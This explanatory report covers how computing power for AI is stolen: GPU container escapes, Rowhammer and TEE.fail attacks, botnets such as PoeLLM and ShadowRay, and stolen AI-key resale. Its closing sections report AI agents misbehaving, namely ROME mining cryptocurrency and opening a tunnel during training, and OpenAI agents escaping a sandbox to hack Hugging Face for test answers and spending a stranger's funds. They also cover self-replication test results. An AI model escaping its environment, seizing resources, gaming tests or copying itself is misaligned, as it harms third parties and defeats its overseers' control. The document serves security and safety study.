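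An error in ordinary software offered a more direct route to computing time. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives customers' containers access to GPUs, and in July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in it rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a malicious container could escape its partition and gain root access (full administrative control) on the host machine. The attacker needed only the ability to run a container there, which many AI clouds sell to anyone, and the exploit took three lines of code. Someone with root access can generally start jobs on every GPU in the server. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025), so only machines that their operators haven't updated are still vulnerable.

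### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Some weaknesses are in the memory hardware, so an update can't remove them. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in tightly packed rows. If a program reads one row often enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip their bits. Attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for about a decade.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory, can work on GPUs. It reports up to eight flipped bits on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. The attacker had to run an ordinary program on a GPU shared with the victim. A single flipped bit could cut the accuracy of the victim's model from 80% to 0.1%. The attack sabotaged the model but gave the attacker no extra computing time. Nvidia advised owners to switch on error correction, which repairs single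 flipped bits. This stopped the attack but could slow AI work on the card by up to 10%.

In spring 2026, three independent teams used flipped bits to gain control of the host computer's memory, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. One of the attacks, GDDRHammer, produced 64 times as many flips as the earlier work.

In August, the GPUHammer team published GPUThor, an attack that works even with error correction on. Like GPUHammer, it needs only an unprivileged program on the GPU. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a test in which the attack caused 11 errors in one day that the card could detect but not repair. Each error aborted all the jobs on the card. In one further case, the card "corrected" three flipped bits to the wrong value without any warning.

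The attack can also give an ordinary program root access to the host. The Hacker News reports this for the A6000, while The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports it for all four workstation models the researchers tested. The Next Web also reports that a takeover now takes 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's methods. This comparison probably applies to cards with error correction off, since error correction stops GPUHammer.

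Nvidia now recommends combining error correction with a feature that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. It also advises owners to watch for memory errors and limit untrusted programs. The researchers add that untrusted tenants shouldn't share a physical GPU, and they believe a complete fix needs new hardware.

The threat to frontier clusters looks smaller. All four models use GDDR6 memory, and the researchers found no flipped bits in HBM, the type used in the H100 and its successors. However, according to The Next Web, the paper warns that the takeover might still work on the older A100. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls the attack only "partially effective". Shared workstations and small clouds with cheaper cards are therefore the most exposed.

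### False attestation for under $1,000

The TEE.fail attack, which researchers disclosed in October 2025, defeated the attestation system itself. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that records the data passing between a server's CPU and its memory. The data is encrypted, but Intel's method always produces the same encrypted text when the same data is written to the same place in memory, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret. The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine and could then sign false reports for any other machine.

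The attackers passed Nvidia's attestation while running jobs without any of the protections. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, along with a forged CPU report, and did not break the key inside an Nvidia GPU. A customer could therefore have believed that a job was hidden from the host when it was not.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, so a remote intruder or an ordinary cloud customer could not carry out the attack. The equipment costs under $1,000 second-hand, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a device.

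Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD, whose processors the researchers also attacked, gave the same reason for planning no fix. Intel has also indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors. Some services have responded by accepting only processors they know to be in a secure building.

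### When the owner is the attacker

Vendors exclude many physical attacks because they design these features for clouds, where the operator's guards and locks are supposed to keep strangers away from the machines. Stronger protection can also limit how much memory a chip can encrypt. Chuang and colleagues explain that an earlier Intel design, which avoided the weakness they exploited, could encrypt only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the method to reach a terabyte, which large servers need.

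Nvidia's threat model covers somewhat more than Intel's or AMD's. According to Gu and colleagues, it includes an attacker who intercepts the traffic between CPU and GPU or removes the GPU from the server. It excludes an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the circuits, since this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But Nvidia's protection depends on the CPU, so a physical attack that Intel or AMD excludes can undermine it.

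Guards and locks do not protect chips from an attacker who runs the datacenter. A company with smuggled GPUs can open its own servers, take as long as it likes and destroy a few chips while learning to defeat their security features. It can also gain far more than an ordinary thief. The example training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $31 million at rental prices, so spending $1,000 on equipment for the attack would be negligible.

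An H100 works normally with confidential computing switched off, and no outsider has to approve its jobs, so such an owner currently doesn't need to attack anything. Attestation would restrict the owner only if the chip refused to work without permission, or if the law required regular reports from it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that protection against tampering is essential for such rules, because the chip's users may try to break them.

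*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests judging protection against several levels of attacker instead of calling a chip "tamper-proof". Attackers with few resources would mostly look for weak firmware or disguise their jobs, while better-equipped ones could also physically attack selected chips. However, even hobbyists could afford the physical attack TEE.fail. It targeted the exposed connection between a CPU and its memory, and a lock built inside a GPU would be much harder to reach.

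*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to each AI chip. The processor could enforce rules such as a limit on total training compute, and the design would be open to inspection so that rival states could trust it. The enclosure would have to withstand tampering by those same states, a much higher standard than vendors set for today's features.

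### What the newest chips improve

Confidential computing on Hopper has a weakness when a job uses several GPUs, because Nvidia removed encryption from the NVLink connections in the multi-GPU mode to improve performance. The operator therefore has to give one tenant the whole group of connected GPUs and trust that nobody is tapping the links.

Blackwell can encrypt these links. It also lets an operator divide an eight-GPU server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran separate tenants on one server at the same time. However, they found that the host still controls how the switches connecting the GPUs route data, and that a tenant cannot verify the switches' routing tables through attestation.

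Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states the B100 does, but its tests did not include that chip. Yin and Wang, who did test a Blackwell GPU, describe its memory as behind a firewall but unencrypted, which fits the nearly unchanged calculation speed they measured.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack. Nvidia calls it the first trusted environment on this scale, and its product page lists the rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as in full production. This should let much larger jobs run without the host being able to see them. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would still need 139 such racks, and the traffic between them would need separate protection. Rubin racks use Nvidia's Vera CPUs. Chuang and colleagues tested only Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show whether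 Vera has the same weakness.

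## How intruders take over exposed GPU servers and cloud accounts

Most thieves of computing power search the internet for servers that accept commands from anyone, or for cloud passwords left in public. This way, they never have to defeat a chip's security features. The owner may be a start-up with two servers, a university department or someone with a powerful computer at home. The thieves then mine cryptocurrency, resell access to AI models or run their own models.

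### Why small operators are easier to rob

A large AI company can keep its management plane on a separate network and pay people to monitor it, but at a small company, whoever set up the GPUs may have to maintain them alongside other work. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that in the second half of 2025 attackers increasingly got into cloud systems through software that customers had installed and had to maintain themselves, while Google's own infrastructure remained secure. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but most of the cases below fit it.

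Some of this software doesn't ask for a password. The first specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call outside tools, left authentication out of the core design. The Hacker News notes that the authorisation step added in March 2025 is still optional. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 12,520 MCP services it could reach in late April 2026 and more than 21,000 about a week later. Only about 90 advertised a tool that runs commands on the host machine. If it had no password, such a tool could let a stranger use the machine much as its owner does.

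Other programs are safe until the owner changes a setting. TechInformed explains that Ollama, which runs open-weight models on a person's own computer, normally accepts requests only from that computer. An owner who wants to use the model from a laptop elsewhere can open Ollama to the network, but may accidentally open it to the whole internet.

Small operators can also be slow to install updates. LiteLLM is a gateway that companies use to send requests to several AI models. Its developers fixed a serious flaw in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. One attacker began scanning widely for vulnerable servers in May and was still finding new victims months later.

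A gateway like LiteLLM also stores its owner's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one place, so a single break-in can expose them all. *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments* reports that in March 2026 an attacker published two poisoned versions of the LiteLLM package, which has roughly 97 million downloads a month. Users noticed quickly, but the attack still affected about 2,500 victims. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, took that figure from public sources and gave it in TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'*.

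Intruders may also go unnoticed because nobody is watching for them. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) points out that research institutions already use a lot of computing power, so an extra AI job is easy to overlook. One group of spies kept its access to some North American research networks for more than a year.

Large companies have these problems too. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) cites an executive who said his company had sent nearly a dozen emails telling employees that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, was not allowed on its networks, but employees kept trying to download it. But a large company is more likely to have a second layer of defence and someone to notice when the first one fails.

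Attackers scan the internet automatically, so they can find even small operators. Researchers measure this with honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to be attacked. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one that posed as an AI server. Within an hour, strangers were testing what it could do. Over the following month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of them aimed at finding or exploiting AI models and agents. Attackers actively tried to hijack the model 175 times in the last week of that month. The security company GreyNoise logged 91,000 attack sessions against its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. These figures count attempts and don't show how often the same methods succeed against real servers.

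### From a scan to a mining program

PoeLLM, a botnet (a set of hijacked machines that obey one operator), has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026. Black Lotus Labs reconstructed its methods from internet traffic and a sample of the malware. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* describes a sequence that needs almost no work by hand:

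1. The attacker scans the internet for servers that appear to be running LiteLLM or Gotenberg, a program that converts documents to PDF.
2. When a vulnerable server turns up, another machine sends it a specially written request. On LiteLLM servers, this request probably abused a feature for testing connections, which would run a command without checking the sender's role.
3. The command makes the victim's server download the PoeLLM malware.
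4. The malware fetches a poem from the code-sharing site GitHub, takes four words from fixed places and converts each into a number. Together, the numbers form the internet address of the attacker's control server.
5. The malware starts two programs that mine cryptocurrency. It also gives the attacker a way to run other commands.
6. The infected server starts looking for new victims.

The attacker can move the whole botnet to a new control server by changing four words of the poem, and had done this 11 times by the time Black Lotus Labs published its findings. Lumen blocked traffic to the control servers, but Tom's Hardware reports that three of the 12 were still active.

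The researchers found PoeLLM by accident in June while studying a flaw in an unrelated network product. A hacked device contacted an unfamiliar server and then began scanning for other targets. The researchers used traffic records to trace the first version of the poem, dated 13 April. The most common link among the first 900 victims was contact with a Russian mining service, which is good evidence that the attacker wanted money.

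The figure of 3,400 counts every server infected since April, while Ankura (2026) gives a peak of about 800 active machines a day. Hundreds of the victims were running Gotenberg or Gitea, a tool for storing code, and had no obvious connection with AI. A LiteLLM server may not have a GPU, since it passes requests to models elsewhere. One of the attacker's two programs, XMRig, mines Monero, a currency designed to be mined on ordinary processors. PoeLLM therefore shows how easily an attacker can take over AI software, but the number of victims is a poor measure of how much AI computing power the attacker gained.

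Blocking control servers won't stop every botnet of this kind. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, examined malware that attackers had installed through a decoy AI server running Ollama. The malware was disguised as normal system activity, opened a backdoor and could install a miner. Infected machines communicated directly with one another instead of through a single control server.

### NadMesh and its conflicting counters

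NadMesh is a botnet that looks for AI software. QiAnXin XLab, the research lab of a Chinese security company, first observed it spreading widely in early July 2026 (*NadMesh Botnet Analysis*). The operator uses Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to find AI tools such as Ollama and the image generator ComfyUI, and the botnet scans these ahead of most other targets. Every five minutes, it also schedules more scans in the parts of the internet where it has found the largest number of vulnerable machines.

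After a break-in, the malware collects cloud passwords, permissions for computer clusters and a list of the AI models the machine can reach. It installs itself in three ways, so it soon returns if the owner removes one copy. XLab concludes that the operator cares more about what the machine's credentials give access to than about the machine itself.

XLab obtained images of the operator's control panel, but its numbers are inconsistent. One counter shows 17,700 successful or attempted installations in total, while another shows 95,700 in the past 24 hours. One part of the screen lists 16 active bots, and the part beside it lists 12. The panel also shows 3,811 unique keys to Amazon's cloud. The Hacker News observes that this number is the same in both places it appears, though nobody outside the operation has confirmed it.

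XLab's own sensors provide better evidence. They detected almost no sources of NadMesh attacks until late June, then about 139 different internet addresses a day in the first week of July. This suggests a young operation that was growing quickly, though it doesn't show the botnet's size because the sensors detect only some of its attacks.

About 30% of the attack traffic the sensors recorded was aimed at Docker, which runs software in containers, and another 22% at Jenkins, which automates software builds, so AI tools were not the main target. The attack on MCP tools, which is first on the operator's own list of priorities, made up 0.78%. The other attacks still put an AI server at risk, since it may well run Docker too.

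Three months earlier, Censys had found another operator breaking into exposed ComfyUI servers to mine cryptocurrency on their GPUs and resell their internet connections. That operator could use only the servers' existing computing power. A stolen cloud key can be worth more because it may let the thief start new machines in a large datacenter.

### ShadowRay and the open scheduler

The ShadowRay attacks took over whole clusters through Ray, an open-source framework that divides AI jobs among many servers. Anyone who can reach Ray's control page can submit a job without a password. Security databases list this as a critical flaw, but Ray's developers dispute the label because they intended Ray to run only inside a protected network. Owners therefore can't rely on an update to fix it and have to close off access themselves.

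Attackers first exploited the unpatched flaw in Ray between September 2023 and March 2024, according to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported that attackers had returned in early November 2025 using the same flaw. This time the malware spread by itself. It submitted a job to an exposed cluster, used Ray's own functions to reach the cluster's other servers, and then attacked other clusters. FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) lists cryptocurrency mining, data theft and flooding outside websites with traffic among the uses of the hijacked machines.

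Closing one of the attackers' accounts made little difference. GitLab, a code-sharing site, removed their malicious code on 5 November, but eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that they quickly moved elsewhere.

The same article quotes the researchers' count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they discovered the first attacks. An exposed server isn't necessarily infected, and some of these may have been small test machines. But ShadowRay is probably a greater threat to AI computing power than PoeLLM, because many Ray clusters have Nvidia GPUs that are already connected and set up to share large jobs.

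### Counting exposed Ollama hosts

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys to scan the internet for exposed Ollama servers. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 different computers in 130 countries that answered as Ollama servers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations in total, or about 41 per computer.

Most of the computers did not appear steadily. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 23,000 of them, or 13%, accounted for most of the activity. The rest may have been online only briefly. The researchers may also have counted some computers more than once, because home internet connections often change their addresses. The 23,000 figure is therefore a better guide to how many computers an intruder could reliably use.

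The computers were in homes as well as cloud datacenters. A little over 30% were in China, and the United States and Germany were among the other countries with the most (The Hacker News, 2026). Nearly half were set up to let the model call outside tools, such as programs that run code. On those computers, an intruder could do more than generate text, for example reach other systems on the owner's network.

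Anyone can use a model on an open Ollama server without breaking in, just by sending it a request, but this is still use without the owner's consent. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs watched three operators do this on its decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers. Two connected the models to software that automatically searches for security holes. The third used a model to run a programming agent with instructions meant to suppress its refusals.

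The count doesn't include the computers' GPUs, so it can't show how much AI work they could do together. A laptop with a small model and a server with eight H100s each count as one host.

### How thieves get and test AI keys

In 2024, the security company Sysdig published the first cases of what it named LLMjacking, the use of AI models at someone else's expense. Many cases begin with an API key, a string of characters that one program uses as a password to another.

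Criminals were taking over cloud accounts before they began targeting AI models. The Hacker News' *TRIPLESTRENGTH Hits Cloud for Cryptojacking, On-Premises Systems for Ransomware* (2025) describes a group that used stolen passwords and browser cookies to start large machines and mine cryptocurrency on them. In later attacks, the group added its own accounts to the victim's project as billing contacts. It also sold access to hacked accounts. Google responded by requiring a second proof of identity at login and by recording sensitive billing changes more clearly.

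The most detailed account of LLMjacking is a report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. They published it on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Jamie Collier, an adviser in the Google group, said in the article that the group had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now saw an organised trade.

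Some thieves collect keys that programmers have accidentally left in public code. In an experiment reported by GBHackers (2025), Entro Labs published working Amazon cloud keys on sites such as GitHub. Attackers began exploring what the keys could do after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case.

The thief then has to find out which keys work. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* describes one attacker who asked each model for a one-token answer, the shortest possible. Such a request costs almost nothing and is too small to set off most alarms about unusual use.

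More often, according to Google, the thief gets in with a stolen cloud credential. This may be a key for an automated account or a session token, which proves that someone has already logged in. A session token lets the thief skip the password and the second proof of identity, so Google's stricter logins don't stop the use of stolen tokens. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes how a group that Google calls UNC6993 set up a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in text that contained an active token.

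Intruders can also get in through malware on a programmer's computer. Newer malware searches the settings files of AI tools, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. These files often contain paid keys in plain text.

Companies can be victims even if they don't use AI. In several cases that Mandiant investigated, the cloud provider's AI services were switched off in the company's account, and the intruders turned them on. One attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go plans and chose the expensive models. The attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to get around usage limits, and watched the provider's billing page to track the growing costs. Google calls this "burn and rotate", according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

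Mandiant saw unauthorised charges above $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million before victims cut off access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Companies considered these cases serious enough to call in specialists, so they are probably worse than the average theft.

### The market for stolen models

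People who steal keys often leave the selling to others. Google uses the name "LLM Mixers" for services that combine many stolen keys behind one access point, measure each customer's usage and hide where requests come from. If an owner cancels one key, the service can switch to another.

One of these services, Jet Night, sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month and claims to offer the most advanced models. A similar legal subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night could make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One thief who supplied it ran up a bill of almost $1 million on a victim's account in under eight hours, by calling AI models over half a million times. If those calls made up the whole bill, each cost about $2. A short chat costs far less, so customers were probably running long jobs such as programming agents.

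Jet Night has repeatedly announced service interruptions, which Google attributes to victims who discovered the theft and cancelled their keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that some sellers offer "guaranteed access", with a free replacement if the first account stops working.

Estimates of the discounts vary. LB.ua reports Google's figure of up to 97%, while Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found 70% to 90% off some subscriptions. Techzine cites 40% to 60% for an earlier campaign. These figures may all be correct, because the sellers offer different things, including personal subscriptions, company accounts and calls to a model. Despite the discounts, the average price of a stolen account more than doubled during 2026. Collier explains that buyers will pay much more for a company's account than for a private one.

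Okta found that some sellers of cheap AI access sign up for accounts under false identities rather than relying on a hacked company. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* studied resellers that use fraudulent accounts or share one account among many customers, especially in China, where some AI companies don't offer their services. In nearly half of calls, the reseller secretly substituted a cheaper model for the one requested. Resellers also recorded customers' prompts and the models' answers, which they could use for fraud or to train another model.

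Some customers buy stolen access for reasons other than price. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found in 2024 that buyers included people whom AI companies had banned and organisations in countries under sanctions. Criminals also want to avoid being identified. AI companies close accounts that they connect with hacking, and Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that a payment method can lead investigators to a suspect. Requests made through a stolen company account appear to come from a legitimate customer. One security officer told Axios that even activity in the middle of the night may not look suspicious, because companies expect AI agents to work at odd hours.

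### Mining compared with resale

Google expects criminals to prefer reselling access to AI models over mining cryptocurrency, because reselling makes money quickly. It also allows larger thefts, which supports Google's expectation. An intruder who mines on a hijacked server can use only that server's chips, while a thief with a key to a commercial model can use the provider's datacenters up to the spending limit the provider sets for the victim.

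Mining probably earns less than the rental price, because otherwise owners would mine with their GPUs instead of renting them out. At the price of $4.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, a miner would therefore probably earn less than $288 in eight hours from a server with eight H100s. Jet Night's supplier used almost $1 million of AI services in about the same time. An intruder would need nearly 28,000 H100s to take computing power with that rental value in eight hours.

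The thief earns less than the victim loses, however. $1 million of AI use would sell for $30,000 at a 97% discount, or $600,000 at 40% off. Jet Night charges a flat monthly fee, so it would need about 16,700 customers to take in $1 million in a month. The reseller and the thief also have to share the money. Even $30,000 is about 100 times the most that the miner could probably earn from one server, though a botnet might have many servers.

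Mining still has advantages, because the thief doesn't need customers and a slow drain on a server may go unnoticed for much longer than a sudden $100,000 bill. Some intruders also don't look for the most profitable use of what they hijack. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes an intruder who mined cryptocurrency on a hijacked LiteLLM server that had permission to use the paid models on Amazon's Bedrock service. PoeLLM's operator also chose mining, even though many of its victims ran gateways to AI models. Intruders will probably keep mining wherever they have a machine but no valuable key, or don't check for one.

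### Intruders who install their own models

Some intruders use the victim's computers to run a model they bring with them. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, has done this inside hacked cloud systems. Ticong reports that the group installed an open-weight model. UNC6508 has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, and has also tried to steal their AI research.

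This arrangement saves a spy money and keeps the requests away from AI companies, which might notice a hacking attempt. Google's wording is cautious, though, and public reports don't include the model's size or the number of GPUs it used.

Criminals do the same on a smaller scale. Le Café du Geek reports that Google found automated programs that look for exposed Ollama servers and install the attacker's models on them. The server's owner pays for the electricity those models use.

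ITmedia describes a more ambitious case that Mandiant investigated. An intruder found a GitHub access token that a programmer had exposed by mistake, and used it to enter the victim's Google Cloud account. The intruder switched on a paid AI service, installed LiteLLM and an AI agent, and opened them to the internet. The intruder also requested a larger quota of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and started several large machines. SiliconANGLE dates what appears to be the same case to April 2026.

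The intruder also connected a model to the victim's documents so that the model could look up information in them before answering. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, is a form of inference because it changes what the model reads but not its weights. The case also shows that a spending limit may not keep a small cloud account small, because a thief who controls the account can ask for a higher limit.

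A botnet may also be able to divide AI work among many machines. Flare's *Mycelium Framework* describes what it calls the first "AI-as-a-service" botnet. The software gives each hijacked machine tasks that suit its hardware and retries failed ones, much like the scheduler in an ordinary cluster. Separate tasks are far easier to spread across such machines than the training of a single model, which requires all the machines to keep exchanging results.

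In the known cases, intruders used stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency, resell access to models, run models and sometimes attack other computers. None of these investigators reports an intruder training a model on hijacked machines. Most intruders would have little reason to try, because the owner may cut off access at any moment, leaving them with a half-trained model that earns nothing.

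That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because honeypots record break-ins and network sensors record connections to control servers and mining services. Neither would easily reveal what a real victim's GPUs were calculating. Fine-tuning an existing model can take a single server a few hours, and from outside it could look much like any other AI job. UNC6508 was inside some research networks for more than a year, which would have been long enough to do a lot of training if it had found GPUs.

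## AI agents that take computing power without permission

AI agents, which can use programs and other tools without step-by-step instructions, have also used computers without permission. The clearest case of an agent taking GPU time comes from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. In most other public cases, agents were looking for data or test answers and used other people's machines only to get that information.

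### ROME and the mining traffic

The Alibaba-linked team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an open-source model for programming and similar work. In this method, the model attempts a task in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code. The result is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights based on the score.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations early one morning. Training servers were probing the internal network and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team training the agent first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times, in several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.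 The logs showed that the agent had started the actions behind the traffic.

The team concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. The agent had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection to an outside address through which someone there could send commands back. It did both without being prompted to, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

The description is only a few paragraphs long and includes no logs. It doesn't say how many GPUs were involved, how long the mining lasted or how much money it earned. It also doesn't identify who controlled the outside address or the account that would have received the coins.

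These gaps allow other explanations. A human intruder might well leave a miner and a tunnel on a hijacked server. The match with the training episodes is good evidence against a break-in unrelated to the agent, but it doesn't prove that the agent thought of mining itself. The team built its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and one of them could have contained a hidden miner that started when the agent ran the code. The team doesn't discuss this possibility, although it later tested the model on tasks with malicious files planted in existing code.

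Press reports have mostly accepted that the agent acted by itself, but they differ on why. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the agent to explore unusual actions. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) describes the mining as an attempt to acquire resources, which safety researchers had long predicted. The team's phrase, "instrumental side effects", could support either view. But the team doesn't show that mining improved the agent's score, and the coins would have helped the agent only if it could spend them.

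### What OpenAI's agents took

OpenAI has published far more detail about its own incidents. The most serious happened in July 2026, during a test of how well its models could write code that exploits known software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident with the model evaluator METR and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face.

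The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters. They also took over a container that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it to relay requests to other sites. Modal's technology chief told Axios that the customer had left the container open, so anyone on the internet could run code in it, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

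Some of the computing power the agents used belonged to OpenAI. The agents used a shared software service as a message board, and on 4 July their heavy traffic made it unavailable. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a research cluster and used stolen credentials to create new network equipment in OpenAI's cloud account. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Fast Company Middle East, this cluster ran virtual machines and was separate from the GPU clusters with access to model weights.

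A smaller case from May resembles the account thefts described earlier. During unrelated training work, agents found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed. One agent used a token to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service.

All of these were unauthorised uses of computing resources, but OpenAI's account describes agents using the machines to find answers, pass messages and reach other systems. It doesn't describe them training or running models there, so they probably took little computing power compared with the access they gained.

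Most of OpenAI's later disclosures did not involve taking computing power. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face* covers six reports from September, including one about an agent that uploaded files to the internet without asking the user because it needed a web page to cite. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in October, reports cases involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a model that had no funds for a coding task and spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet.

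Agents also left messages for one another on a German wiki and ten other websites, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. This used a little of other people's server capacity, but it is closer to spam than to theft of computing power. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents by 26 September. That total covers many kinds of activity, so it is a poor guide to how often agents take computing power.

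### What a model would need to copy itself

A developer can normally stop a model by shutting down the machines it runs on. This would not work if the model had copied itself to machines elsewhere, and each copy could make more. METR analysed this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for replication and preferred to measure general autonomy.

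A model would have to complete four steps:

1. **Obtain the weights.** A closed frontier model would have to get about a terabyte out of its developer's network, which limits on outgoing data can slow down. An open-weight model can simply download its own weights.
2. **Obtain machines with enough memory.** Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13.
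3. **Pay or hide.** Two rented H100s cost $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,600 to $5,800 a month, so the model would need an income and an account with a provider. On stolen machines, it would need to keep the owner from noticing.
4. **Persist.** The copies have to survive restarts and changed passwords, and spread at least as fast as people remove them.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures such abilities separately. Its main result, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), was that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 types of task. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would pass. Being able to do each step also doesn't mean a model can do them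 all in a row.

The institute later found that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

### Copying a model onto a hacked server

In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a machine and then copy themselves onto it. In an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts, but it already had access to the target machine.

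Each agent received a single prompt telling it to break into a web server, find login details and install a working model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Some models often refused the task, which greatly affects their success rates.

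| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
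| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

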